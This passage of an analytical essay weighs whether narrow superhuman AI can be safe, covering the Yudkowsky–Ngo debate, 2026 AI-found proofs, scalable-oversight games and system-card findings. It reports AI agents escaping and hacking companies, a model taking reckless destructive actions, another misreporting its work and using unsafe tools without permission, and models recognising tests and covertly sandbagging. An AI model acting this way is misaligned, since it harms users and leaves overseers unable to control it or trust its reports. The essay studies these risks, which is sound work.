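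Carlsmith's simplification matters little if *k* is close to 1, because one number then predicts the other fairly well. If *k* is small, the simplification leaves out the option of making an AI much better at research while leaving it bad at everything a takeover requires.

### From theorems to science

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed using AI to make progress on alignment faster than people can. He thought this might be fairly safe, because the AI would be solving intellectual problems rather than pursuing outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world. He said an intellectual problem is dangerous when solving it requires a powerful mind to think about a subject in which harmful strategies are easy to find.

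Ngo then asked about an AI trained to prove theorems set by another AI until it was far better at mathematics than any human. He saw no reason why it should end up with goals about the world. Yudkowsky largely agreed. He said that if aliens offered an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem in number theory, he would try to build a *shallow* mind. It would learn a vast number of simple proof patterns by playing against itself and search through them very deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but it was consistent with his model of intelligence.

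Yudkowsky warned Ngo that people who don't know what proving theorems takes will imagine it as more separate from other skills than it is. He argued that humans do mathematics by reusing the reasoning their ancestors applied to chipping handaxes and dealing with each other. Ngo answered that ignorance can also mislead in the other direction, because we lump abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, giving the example that someone who didn't know about eyes and ears would assume that anything able to see could also hear.

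Ngo expected *k* to be small because evolution shaped humans to gain power over their surroundings and each other, and hardly at all to do science. He thought an AI as good at science as Einstein should therefore be easier to build than one equally exceptional at conquest. Yudkowsky granted that this was broadly true, but thought Ngo would overestimate how far an AI could get in science without the other abilities. He said a system trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world at the level of a "village idiot", but he was more worried about one at the level of Einstein.

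Ngo and Yudkowsky then discussed science, which Yudkowsky considered much more difficult than proof. A machine can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific answer. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model that world. It usually has to design experiments too, which is a form of planning. Ngo proposed removing the planning by having the AI study data from a particle collider that it had neither built nor run. Yudkowsky agreed that this would meaningfully reduce the danger, to a level somewhere between mathematics and active science, but he knew of no pivotal act that used only that ability.

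Ngo next suggested that an AI might understand only shallowly how to affect the world, much as GPT-3 had a shallow grasp of language. Developers could check by testing the system on a case slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky would have liked to predict that GPT-4 might learn to multiply 27 by 18 but still be unable to find the area of a 27-by-18-metre rectangle. He admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown the two tasks to be very close. That supported his side of the argument, since it suggested that shallow skills don't stay separate for long.

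Ngo also described an AI with a limited attention span. Its developers would train it on experiments lasting a few hours or days, and it would be very good at those, but it would forget what it was doing over a week or a month. Yudkowsky already counted such limits among his own tactics for reducing danger, and said developers should keep the span short and lengthen it only as far as the task requires. He did not think such tactics would be enough to make the AI safe. One language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) had kept working at about 4,000. An AI can also get around a limit on its memory if anything it is allowed to see depends on what happened earlier.

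Yudkowsky repeatedly asked what anyone would do with an intelligence weakened in these ways. He said that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock.

### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars is an argument that *k* is large. An AI that can drive red cars also knows how to drive blue ones, because the skill is the same. A designer can ask for a system that refuses to drive blue cars, but then only the AI's preferences prevent it from using the skill.

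Proving theorems and deceiving people differ, and an AI would learn them from different data and feedback. But both involve breaking a goal into smaller goals and trying another route when one fails, so some skill would probably carry over, though perhaps not enough to eliminate the safe window.

Yudkowsky's position in the debate was more qualified than the analogy suggests. He expected that a system superhuman enough at almost any task would generalise to taking over the world, but said the speed would depend on the task. He thought theorem proving was plausibly one of the slower cases. Profitable tasks seemed much worse to him, as did every task he could think of that would save the world.

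### A prover nobody has to trust

Arbital's example of a sealed theorem prover comes from a dialogue in which Alice and Bob keep finding ways for an untrusted AI to escape its box and adding restrictions to stop it. By the end, the AI can only output proofs in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (the standard foundation of mathematics), and a machine checks each proof and then throws it away. People learn only that the theorem they chose is provable, presumably because a proof that someone reads could carry a message.

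Arbital doesn't count this oracle as pivotal, but adds that if a reader thought of a way to save the world with it, MIRI would make it a high-priority line of research.

The claim that a program never reveals a password can be stated as a theorem once somebody has defined exactly what "reveals" means. A sealed oracle could therefore do part of the verification that Carlsmith hopes will transform computer security, and nobody would have to trust the oracle. This would strengthen the world's defences without ending the acute risk period. An oracle can't prove that an AI is aligned, because nobody knows how to state that in set theory. Yudkowsky told Ngo that helping to solve alignment had no significant overlap with producing a machine-readable proof.

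### The proofs of 2026

In 2021 a superhuman theorem prover was hypothetical. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced eight days later that the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step of a proof.

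The checking was a lot like Arbital's dialogue. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a public library of formal mathematics. Two independent tools confirmed that the new proof proved exactly that statement. Several checkers then examined an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original files could not affect them. The whole process took about a day, and nobody had to trust Claude or understand the argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a prediction from *Quanta Magazine* that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

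Arbital's page on pivotal acts correctly listed proving the Riemann hypothesis, along with curing cancer, among events that would not be pivotal. A proof would be a major advance in number theory, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Yudkowsky still took the proof as a warning. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Nobody can make a bomb from that uranium, but the same process may soon produce material that could be used in one. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including improving AI.

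Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, concludes nearly the opposite, that "the window exists". AI became superhuman at research before it gained broad autonomy in the real world, and Snider considers this order lucky because companies were training their models for both. Claude kept working on the problem, and there were no reports of it hacking a university to find someone else's solution.

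The proofs do support Ngo's position. An AI can now outdo every living mathematician on some of the hardest problems, and it has not disempowered anyone. This makes it hard to keep believing that superhuman ability at any deep intellectual task puts an AI above the danger threshold. But the proofs are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than they seem, because he allowed from the start that mathematics might be an exception.

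But the systems that found the proofs look nothing like his shallow prover. When one of its models disproved a famous conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) stressed that it was a general-purpose reasoning model, with no special training for mathematics. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how, that September, its agents solved a 90-year-old question about the equations of fluid motion. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, and they sent each other 2.7 million messages. The answer came 88 hours after the first agents started. The companies did not build Ngo's forgetful AI, limited to a few days' work. They had little reason to, since long projects are among the most valuable things an AI can do.

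When a general system like this does no harm, outsiders can't easily tell whether it lacks the skills for a takeover, has them but doesn't want to use them, or wants to use them but is contained. OpenAI isolated and monitored its agents throughout the project, so containment is a possible explanation. Only a lack of skill would make the system passively safe, but Snider relies mostly on good behaviour, praising a Claude trustworthy enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks. That is evidence that developers can align quite capable systems, but much weaker evidence about how capable a system has to be before it is dangerous.

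In an old thought experiment, an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the whole solar system into computers to do it. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Claude found the proof without doing this, but that doesn't by itself show that Claude is aligned, because an AI with no idea how to seize a planet would also have left the solar system alone.

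Snider's claim about the order of events is also doubtful. AI agents had escaped from OpenAI and hacked other companies earlier that year, which looks like substantial real-world autonomy. One commenter asked Snider how research differed from such autonomy, apart from not needing a robot.

How much the AI did on its own varied from proof to proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right analogue of that setting. By his account, Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, credits "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. A cautious project would want roughly this division of labour, in which a person chooses the direction and the AI does the superhuman part.

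It may not be necessary for long. On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds of solutions to open problems, most of them from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per solution, which rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. It also reports that about 42% of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, but when it was written, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This matters for any plan based on checked proofs, because a perfect proof of slightly the wrong theorem would pass every check. Experts can compare the two statements for a famous conjecture, but if the claim is that some piece of software is secure, an attacker might be able to exploit the mismatch.

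It is still unclear how far the skill extends beyond mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This has some support, since none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees on any task taken from its work. An AI that can't match a good analyst may not be ready to outwit a government, but it may also not be ready to run a pivotal act, which would involve plenty of unglamorous work that nobody can check automatically.

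### Exploits are easy to check too

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because its hacking ability had improved sharply. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to *exploit* software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on whether the model was much better at *finding* flaws in practice.

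A computer can check whether an exploit works, just as it can check whether a proof is valid. If AI gets good at whatever people can test conclusively, hacking should improve along with mathematics, while winning an election or commanding an army may lag behind. In that case *k* is not a single number, because skill at proving theorems might bring a lot of skill at breaking into computers but very little at manipulating people.

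Breaking into computers is the takeover skill that matters most for containment. An AI that can't persuade its operators to release it could still escape through a flaw in the software around it. Fixing a flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, so nobody can train an AI to have that knowledge only when it helps defenders. Anthropic instead gave Mythos to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first, which might raise the capability at which an AI becomes dangerous a little before other models caught up.

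Epoch's distinction shows that an AI can be better at one part of hacking than another, though in this case the imbalance seems to favour attackers. Defenders benefit most from finding flaws, because they can patch what they find, while exploiting flaws is mainly useful to attackers.

### Designing the danger out

Since general training won't reliably produce a harmless specialist, some researchers want to design one. The best design Yudkowsky could offer is an AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and a single use for it, with an alarm that shuts down the line of research if the AI starts reasoning about human or artificial minds. He expects this to fail too, but he prefers it to a set of AIs that watch each other for signs of deception, because those AIs would have to be good at thinking about deception.

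One reader asked how he could know that the necessary technology can be designed without thinking about minds. Another objected that even a superintelligence couldn't develop it by reasoning from published papers, and would need many intermediate steps and a great deal of labour, probably by robots. If so, the specialist would have to run large-scale experiments and lose the safety that comes from only studying other people's data.

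Karnofsky discusses milder limits in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. An AI might care only about the next few hours, and so have no reason to behave well now in order to gain power later. It might be able to help with alignment research but know nothing about human psychology. Or it might have strange aims that are easily satisfied. He also distinguishes training an AI to write the code a particular person would write from training it to write whatever code achieves a goal. An AI that imitates a person has much less room for dangerous surprises, but it is also likely to get less done. He expects that in a competitive world, systems without such limits will eventually be more powerful. Combining many limited AIs into a team would recover some of the lost power, but it might also bring back some of the danger.

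*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both attach probabilities to their conclusions. The system is meant to have no goals, so it should have no reason to seek power, however much it understands. In the terms of the earlier example, Bengio hopes to keep takeover skill from leading to takeover attempts, rather than to keep the skill low.

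The obvious objection is that an AI that answers questions well enough can easily be made into an agent. A person or a short program only has to ask it which action would best achieve a goal, carry out the answer, and ask again. Bengio's design would still remove the danger that the AI itself turns on its makers, but not the danger that a user builds an agent out of it. Yudkowsky's point about experiments also applies, since an AI scientist that never chooses what to observe will probably learn slowly.

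Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail for other systems. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action leads to harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. To do this, it must understand the consequences of the agent's plans about as well as the agent does, so it must become more capable as the agents do. It also can't restrain agents whose owners decline to install it.

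K. Eric Drexler would let AI act as an agent, but only on small jobs. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that advanced AI could be a growing collection of services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Each service would perform a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One might design a part and another test it. Other services would develop new AI, so the collection could improve quickly without any one of them having plans for the world. For a pivotal act such as uploading, people would divide the engineering among the services and direct the overall project themselves.

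The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued against this sort of hope in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). People will pay more for a system that acts than for one that advises, because waiting for a human to approve each step is slow. Agents should also become more intelligent, since they can choose what to learn from and what to compute next. On this view, a company that builds only tools will lose to one that builds agents, even if tools would have been enough for the pivotal act.

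The mathematics of 2026 partly supports both Drexler and Branwen. The October results look a lot like Drexler's services, with a fixed question, a few hours of computing and an answer that a machine can often check. The Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of communicating agents, as Branwen would have expected. But OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the October results to the same internal model that had powered those agents. OpenAI had limited the job, but the model was as general as before, and anyone with access to it could have given it a longer job.

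## How capable an AI can be aligned with confidence?

A general-purpose model keeps its abilities even when its task is narrow, so anyone planning a pivotal act will probably have to trust an AI that could do great harm. The alignable limit, A, depends on how well developers can align an AI and on how well they can tell whether it is aligned. A company might make an aligned superintelligence by luck, but that wouldn't raise A unless the company had good reason to believe it had succeeded.

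Developers get most of their grounds for confidence that a model is aligned by running it and watching what it does. If the model's capability is above the danger threshold, D, running it exposes everyone to the risk the developers are trying to measure.

### Training in safety, working in danger

Yudkowsky's case for a low A, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, starts from how developers train models. They usually let a model act, judge the result, and adjust the model to make bad results less likely, but they can't do this if a result kills the people judging it. So they have to train the model at a level of capability where a misaligned AI is harmless, and the alignment they instil has to hold at a level where a misaligned AI is lethal. Researchers call a difference between training conditions and conditions of use a *distribution shift*.

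Yudkowsky calls the first run of an AI at a dangerous level of capability the "first critical try". Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but a bad enough mistake on this try would leave nobody alive to learn from it. He thinks nearly all of the danger comes from being unable to try again, and that with unlimited retries people would work out alignment within a hundred years. The first critical try might also happen by accident. His examples of dangerous systems include an AI that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks. A company could start such a system believing it was running another routine test.

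Developers could shrink the shift between training and deployment by training the AI on the real task, but nobody can practise a pivotal act. The AI is therefore useful for the act only if its skills carry over from cheap, safe exercises to an expensive, dangerous job, and its alignment then has to carry over just as far.

Yudkowsky expects an AI's skills to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. When an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. Nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the developers' wishes in every case they tested but departs from them elsewhere. He gives the example of humans, whom natural selection shaped to leave descendants. The resulting abilities took us to the Moon, but we also used them to invent contraception, which lets us avoid having descendants.

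Becoming more intelligent is a distribution shift too, because a smarter AI has options that a weaker one lacked. Some failures may not exist at safe levels of capability, and others may return after developers seem to have fixed them. One example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. With little evidence either way, Yudkowsky guesses that this problem comes about halfway through the natural sequence of superintelligence alignment problems. If so, about half of the problems would appear only after developers could no longer take good behaviour at face value. That share would be lower if deception were one of the last problems to appear.

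Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory. Yudkowsky grants that this would help if they foresaw all the problems and their solutions still worked when the problems arose for real. But he doubts that anyone can faithfully reproduce a situation in which an AI could overthrow its makers and knows it. Developers can simulate that situation and train the AI not to attempt a takeover, but he expects this patch to fail once the AI is much smarter. The staff would also lack relevant experience, because they would have worked only with systems that couldn't beat them.

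Carlsmith accepts the core of this argument, and calls the problem "generalization without room for mistakes". He also points out that people sometimes solve problems of this kind. He is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers have also got some complex projects, such as the Moon landing, right on the first safety-critical try. And an AI only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every one imaginable.

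Carlsmith gives several reasons why an AI is harder to vouch for than Bob. Developers can't always tell whether a complicated action was a good one, so they may reward lies they fail to notice. Even when they can tell, they may not be able to produce the behaviour they want. For example, jailbreaks (prompts that get round safety training) still work on current models, although the models are capable of refusing and anyone can see when they don't. Tasks that take months yield little training data. The AI may be working against its developers, who can't read its thoughts well enough to find out. Safe tests become scarcer as the AI becomes more capable, since a sufficiently manipulative superintelligence might be dangerous even to talk to.

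Above D, then, developers have only indirect evidence of how an AI will behave. Yudkowsky thinks they can infer very little from this evidence, which would put A barely above D. The distribution shift prevents anyone from directly testing the case that matters, but that alone doesn't establish that developers can infer so little from the cases they can test.

### How much does each model tell us about the next?

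In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak expected future superhuman systems to be largely scaled-up versions of the models of the day. If so, what developers learn from one model remains useful for the next. He also concluded that a safety method that shows no sign of working on current models probably won't work on later ones.

People who expect gradual progress can add that if capability rises in many small steps, each model will differ only slightly from one that people have already used for months. New failures would first appear in a faint or clumsy form, and developers would fix them without ever having to handle a large jump in capability all at once.

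Below D, this describes engineering well. Earlier in 2026, for example, OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People survived the failure, and OpenAI changed its methods because of it. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, isolated its training systems better, and set stricter alignment thresholds. It held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted a big one on 28 August.

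Above D, small steps help much less, because each has to succeed. Suppose the methods that worked on one model have a 99% chance of working on the next. The chance that they work twenty times in a row is about 82%, and seventy times in a row just under 50%. Dividing a leap into small steps makes it safer only if people learn something between steps that raises the odds. Carlsmith thinks they would, because a first success with a dangerous AI is meaningful evidence that the approach works, though every later leap still leaves no room for mistakes.

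The AI's situation might also change suddenly, even if its capability grows gradually. Two successive models might be almost equally capable, but one might have a 5% chance of winning a fight with humanity and the other, after someone connects it to more computers, a 60% chance. A patient AI that wanted power would behave exactly like an aligned one until its odds were good, while an impatient one would try early and fail, alerting people to the danger.

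The gradualist case therefore depends on misaligned AIs misbehaving before they are capable enough to succeed, or failing for reasons unrelated to strategy. The agents that escaped inside OpenAI in May 2026 are encouraging in this narrow respect, since they misbehaved long before they could have gained anything important. But as developers remove the failures they detect, they may eventually be left with only undetectable ones.

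Carlsmith's answer is to study AI behaviour far more thoroughly than anyone can study people. Experiments on humans are slow and expensive, and many would be unethical. Developers can test an AI in a huge variety of safe situations at computer speed, and repeat the tests whenever they change its training. When they find something worrying, such as blackmail, they can vary the situation until they know what triggers it.

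He thinks such work would help a great deal if developers could also be sure that the AI wasn't faking. They would still have to worry about what changes when the AI becomes dangerous, but the AI wouldn't be hiding those changes from them, and they could study similar ones in safe settings. So A depends heavily on whether anyone can rule out faking, and much less on the number of tests.

### How many clean tests are enough?

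If an AI fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance that it passes all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that record is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. When *n* is large, that value is close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed |
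|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in 16 million | about 48 million |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. A developer who saw one failure in three million trials would need roughly 1.7 million more trials without a failure to bring the bound back to one in a million.

The bottom row is the standard of commercial aviation, where Barak puts the rate of fatal accidents at about one in 16 million flights. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took fifty years to fall about a hundredfold. Barak thinks AI will be harder to make safe, partly because it may advance as far in a decade as transport did from bicycles to spaceships. Aviation also has an obvious measure of success, whether the plane landed safely, while a general AI can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

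AI is much easier to test than aircraft because many copies can run at once. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure. One aircraft would need 34 years of continuous flight to reach that total, while 10,000 copies of an AI would need 30 hours.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Copies of one model share its flaws, so 10,000 of them can all miss the same thing. If an AI misbehaves only when it has a real chance of seizing power, three million clean coding tasks put no limit on how often it would misbehave when it had that chance.

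The top row of the table shows that five clean trials would meet Yudkowsky's lenient standard of a 50% chance, if each were a real pivotal act with a real opportunity for betrayal. But nobody could be sure of surviving even one such trial if it failed. A demanding statistician would set a standard hundreds of thousands of times stricter than Yudkowsky's, and both would still lack the evidence they needed.

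Even a very low failure rate may be too high for a large project. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong on each decision has about a 63% chance of going wrong at least once over a million decisions. Whether that matters depends on how many of those decisions could end in catastrophe and whether anyone could intervene.

Barak's goal is an AI that follows its specification to as many nines of reliability as the job requires, and he says nobody knows how to build one. One researcher has warned of an "alignment uncanny valley" before that goal is reached, in which models fail rarely enough to tempt people to trust them with sensitive work, but nobody can get the failure rate as low as that work demands. A company that had seen 10,000 tasks without a failure might feel very comfortable, although that record would be compatible with 300 failures in the next million.

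### Can a weaker AI vouch for a stronger one?

To help them judge a powerful AI, developers can have an AI they already trust supervise a slightly stronger one, then use that one to supervise the next. This is called *nested scalable oversight*. If it worked reliably, the level of capability that can be reliably aligned could rise along with the frontier. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far this method can go.

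They treat oversight as a game between a *Guard* and a *Houdini* who wants to get past it. Each model receives two Elo ratings, the kind that chess players have, one for its skill as Guard and one for its skill as Houdini. If the ratings are *E*_G and *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)).

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance. A Houdini rated 400 points higher leaves it with one chance in eleven, or about 9%.

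Engels and colleagues then ask how these ratings depend on a model's general ability, which they measure with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. They describe the relationship in three phases. Below some minimum ability, players do very badly and small gains in ability make no difference. Above it, skill rises linearly with ability. Skill levels off once a player has mastered the game, as with noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. The pattern held in a simple counting game, which the AI models played by writing programs.

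The team next had models play four games that resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer by talking and voting. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malfunction in a program and the Guard inspects it. In Wargames, an AI at a fictional AI company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it and a third model narrates.

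| Game | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success of nested oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

The gap in the last column is the difference in general ability between the first trusted Guard and the final Houdini. The estimates use whichever number of intermediate steps works best. Debate scores far higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

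In three of the four games, Guards gain more from intelligence than their opponents do, which would help a Guard that is as smart as its opponent. Oversight still does so badly because the Guard here is considerably less smart.

Intermediate steps can help, but every step has to succeed, so the probabilities of success multiply. In an invented game, each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. Against a Houdini 400 points more able, that advantage disappears and the Guard wins 50% of the time. With one intermediate model, each Guard faces an opponent only 200 points more able and wins about 76% of the time. Both Guards have to win, so the overall chance of success is about 58%. With two intermediate models, it falls slightly, to 56%.

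If the Guard has no built-in advantage, oversight has a 9% chance of success with one step and 6% with two. Engels and colleagues prove that adding steps does harm in games of this kind. When the game favours the Houdini at equal ability, bootstrapping only gives the Guard more chances to lose. The practical lesson is to find forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start.

In principle, this research could let people calculate A. Developers would choose the success rate they require and find the largest gap at which oversight still achieves it. By the 2025 estimates, only Debate meets a requirement of 50% at a 400-point gap, and it would not meet a requirement as strict as aviation's.

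These numbers don't establish the real limit, though. The Houdinis misbehaved because researchers told them to, and playing at escape in a story is very different from escaping. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests and were often obvious to humans. In Backdoor Code, smarter models did better mainly because their sabotaged programs were more likely to work, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot. The steps in real oversight also depend on each other, so an error in one could spread to the next or get caught there.

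Engels and colleagues also consider repeated rounds of oversight. If each round has a 10% chance of ending in permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control falls below half after seven rounds. With a 1% chance per round, that takes 69 rounds. A project that needs one aligned AI for one act would face far fewer rounds than a civilisation that keeps training stronger models.

### Better behaved and riskier

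AI companies publish *system cards*, long documents on a new model's abilities and dangers. The 2026 cards contain much encouraging news about how models behave. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, quoted in the online summary *Section 4a*, Anthropic calls the model its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin", but also says that it probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released.

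Those statements are consistent. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but can do ten times as much damage when it does, the expected damage is five times as high. Better average behaviour doesn't show that a developer is keeping up with the growth in capability.

More capable models haven't generally behaved worse in these tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was better aligned than its predecessor on most measures, but less aligned than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Stronger models can follow complicated instructions more accurately, and Barak counts alignment as a capability that improves with resources, at least up to a point. This casts some doubt on the assumption that the chance of successful alignment falls as capability rises. However, the tests mostly measure behavior in situations where nothing terrible can happen, and that behavior could keep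 improving even as a catastrophe became more likely.

The improvement hasn't been perfectly steady. Anthropic's next Mythos model, Mythos 5, scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview on alignment. It sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to do what a user wanted, and researchers who examined its internal workings found that it represented those actions as transgressive while carrying them out. Not knowing the rules can't explain this behavior, so teaching the model the rules more clearly may not fix it.

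OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authority. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

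The improvement is large, and so is the test. But by the rule of three, even a clean record on 54,000 tasks would show only that such behaviour occurred less than about once in 18,000 tasks of the same kind, and Astra's record wasn't clean. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

The companies' overall judgements have become slightly more cautious. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributed the change to uncertainty after new disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic didn't attach a number to either phrase, so an outsider can't tell what standard of confidence the models would meet.

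OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposes a stricter requirement, structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning. A full *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Some safety-critical industries already use them, but OpenAI describes them as an aspiration for AI, because each level of capability brings new complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. This is close to Yudkowsky's complaint, though it comes from a company that trains such models. In *An Alien Mind*, published three days after Astra's release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

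### Models that recognise a test

All this evidence is weaker if a model can tell when someone is testing it. Suppose developers initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is a deceiver, which behaves well whenever it might be in a test but would seize power given a real opportunity. A deceiver that recognises every test will pass them all, just as an aligned model would, so the developers should still put the chance at 20% after a billion clean trials.

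Now suppose the deceiver mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in a thousand times. It would have only about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 independent tests, and a clean record would lower the developers' estimate of the chance that the model is a deceiver from 20% to about 1.2%. So the value of testing depends on how often a deceiver would be fooled, which is hard to measure in a model that may not be a deceiver.

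Models often recognise tests. Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier Claude models did. Mythos 5 also reasoned about how testers would grade it, sometimes without writing this reasoning down. A developer who searches only the model's written reasoning will therefore underestimate its awareness of being tested.

Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* explains that Anthropic tried to get round this by searching the model's internal activity for unspoken awareness of tests and experimenting with suppressing it. If a model behaves just as well when it no longer seems to recognise a test, its good behaviour is less likely to be put on for the test. The method depends on researchers finding the right activity, and a model might represent the same suspicion in some other way.

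OpenAI distinguishes a model that only reasons about how graders will judge it from one that acts on that reasoning in a way that spoils the result. Recognising a test isn't misbehaviour, but it still makes the test less informative about how the model ordinarily behaves.

Astra has also made OpenAI's checks harder to rely on. It controls its written reasoning better than Sol did and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. Astra could do badly on a test without getting caught when researchers told it to. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI admits in the model's card that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". An OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring was very worried that the model was already doing this on safety tasks it disliked.

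OpenAI replies that these findings come mostly from experiments in which people told Astra to evade them, and that without such instructions it breaks fewer rules than Sol. Both points are fair, but they also mean that confidence in Astra depends more on its being aligned, at a time when its developers are less able to check whether it is.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model could complete more difficult tasks on its own from start to finish than the company's earlier models. But it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools and services that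 might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The decision shows that a model can fail alignment tests, and that a company may act on the result even when the model is more capable and nearly ready to sell. Tests that every model passed would be much less informative.

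A is the most that developers can align with the methods they have, so one failed attempt doesn't show that A lies between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra. Different training data or a different grading scheme might have produced a model as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra without its faults. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If it is at least as capable as GPT-6.1 Astra and really is better aligned, then either the September failure didn't mark the limit or the limit rose within two months.

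We can't locate A from the successful models either. OpenAI's standard for release concerns honesty and obedience in everyday work. A model that met it could still betray its makers when it had a real chance of winning, and one that failed it might never do so. Carlsmith similarly argues that an AI that lies or cheats on its tasks because of flawed training wouldn't necessarily kill people and take over the world as soon as it could.

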